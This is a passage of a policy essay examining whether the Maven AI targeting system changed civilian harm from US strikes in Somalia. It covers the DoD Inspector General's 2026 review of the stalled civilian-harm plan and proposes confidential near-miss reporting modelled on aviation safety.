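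About eight months of the "before" period therefore fell under the looser rules. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) investigated strikes in October and November 2017, after the rule change but before Maven. Airwars (2017) lists two civilians killed and five to eight injured in the first of them. A better comparison would split the data into three periods, with breaks in March and December 2017. If the harm per strike jumped after March and stayed level after December, the rule change would be a likelier cause than Maven. But the middle period would contain few strikes, and one of Amnesty's cases, on 6 December 2017, may have come before or after Maven arrived.

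Software delivered to a unit may also go unused. Special operators in Somalia reportedly found the first version of Maven useless and disconnected it. Some of the 153 strikes were therefore probably carried out without Maven, but the military does not disclose which ones.

Changes in reporting are harder to rule out. The study's two minimum figures add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a lower estimate of 91 for the whole campaign from 2007 to late 2025, which counts only incidents with reasonably strong evidence or an American admission. The study therefore seems to include weaker allegations, unless Airwars has since revised its records. The number of such allegations depends more on how many journalists and researchers are looking, and interest in American strikes grew after 2017. The number of strikes is also uncertain. A list drawn from Airwars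 data in *Appendix A* (2023) contains 329 likely American airstrikes in Somalia, but US Africa Command had claimed only 245 of them.

One strike in the "after" period shows how much the answer depends on internal records. On 1 April 2018, an American drone strike killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter in a pickup truck. Africa Command denied for a year that it had killed civilians. According to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), the military's own inquiry found that some of the staff were inexperienced, that they had mistaken the woman and child for a man, and that they had followed standard procedures. Inexperience and looser rules could explain these deaths without any AI, and readers can't tell from Airwars' strike counts whether Maven led people to the truck.

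Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from so few documented cases. The public data are consistent with the investigation's more cautious claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but they do not show that Maven increased harm either. Palantir responded that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the summary includes no evidence for this. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

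### The Inspector General's review

The Pentagon could answer many of these questions with its own records if someone collected them. In May 2026, the department's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), reviewed an August 2022 plan that would have helped. The plan set out 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025, to prevent, record and respond to civilian harm. The review does not examine AI, but learning from errors made with AI would require the same staff and records.

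By February 2025 the department had written policies, hired specialists and opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Then officials proposed to close or shrink the centre, and the Army proposed to scrap the whole plan. The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work had stopped. The steering group of senior officials had met seven times by December 2024 but not again by September 2025. Many of the specialists had left or moved to other jobs. The Army stopped paying for a shared database that was due to open on 1 October 2025, and for the instructors who taught "red teams" to challenge a proposed target. None of the plan's 11 objectives was complete at the deadline.

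The database is most useful for learning from errors. The review assessed ten American combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a function. If each command made one strike based on an outdated image every two years, it could reasonably treat its own case as a fluke, but a shared database would show five a year. The think-tank report *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) similarly reviewed thousands of past incidents to find out how the harm occurred. In one, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces. The database should also include strikes made without AI, both for comparison and because the software may not be the main problem. An article in Lawfare, for example, blames repeated mistakes on a flawed process for choosing targets.

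The department rejected parts of the review. The Under Secretary for Policy said the department was complying with the law on the centre, because the centre still had full-time staff, and saw no need for a new plan to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff disputed the criticism of the steering group and argued that hurrying the study of past cases would make the study worse. The Inspector General replied that keeping a centre open does not by itself enable it to do the work Congress assigned it. The Intercept (2026) reported that the centre's former chief of harm assessments thought the review too mild and called it a "whitewash".

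The review found that hiring was already slow and guidance poor before 2025, and nobody had decided which offices were responsible for each action until the plan's final year. According to an analysis in Just Security, many of the findings match research on the plan under the previous administration. Restoring the lost money would therefore not be enough to make the database work.

### Near-miss reporting

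The database would mainly have recorded actual harm. Aviation also collects reports of near misses, in which somebody noticed a mistake in time. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. Their airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

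The United States set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA confidential accounts of what went wrong, and NASA has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions, then remove identifying details. They warn airlines and regulators about urgent hazards and put the reports in a database that anyone can search. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty from the regulator, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

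A report from the farmland cell might read, "The software marked a launcher. I was about to confirm it when I saw sprinklers. The image was small and I had 40 marks waiting." With a dozen such reports from different units, developers would know which images to collect and trainers would know which errors to cover.

Analysts are less likely to report mistakes if they expect to be blamed. A report would naturally go to the analyst's commander, who also writes the analyst's appraisal and may have set the deadline that caused the problem. In a cell of four people, removing the analyst's name from a report does not hide who wrote it. A military reporting system would therefore need a recipient outside the chain of command and a promise not to punish people for honest mistakes that they report. The promise could not cover every strike that kills civilians, because the law may require an investigation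 and the families are owed an answer.

Secrecy may also prevent other units and the software's developers from learning from these reports. The useful details, such as the image, the sensor and the reason for suspecting a vehicle, are often classified, so the people reading the reports need security clearances and cannot publish everything. The inquiry into the 2018 strike in Somalia stayed out of public view for five years, until The Intercept obtained it through a freedom of information request. Africa Command has also cut back on publishing casualty figures, for what it calls operational security, according to Capital News' *AFRICOM still ‘very transparent’, Langley says amid casualty disclosure concerns* (2025). Its commander pointed out that anyone can still report harm on its website, but villagers cannot report near misses that only the personnel involved know about.

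A workable compromise might be to keep the full report for cleared analysts and send every unit a short description without the place or date. Even a short description such as "The detector confuses irrigation pipes with launch tubes" gives an enemy a hint about how to hide a launcher, so someone would have to weigh that risk against the lives of truck drivers.

Voluntary reports also cannot provide an error rate. Thirty reports about irrigation trucks could mean that the detector makes this mistake constantly, or that one conscientious unit reports every error it notices. Analysts cannot report errors they never noticed, so estimating how many they miss still requires the random sample.
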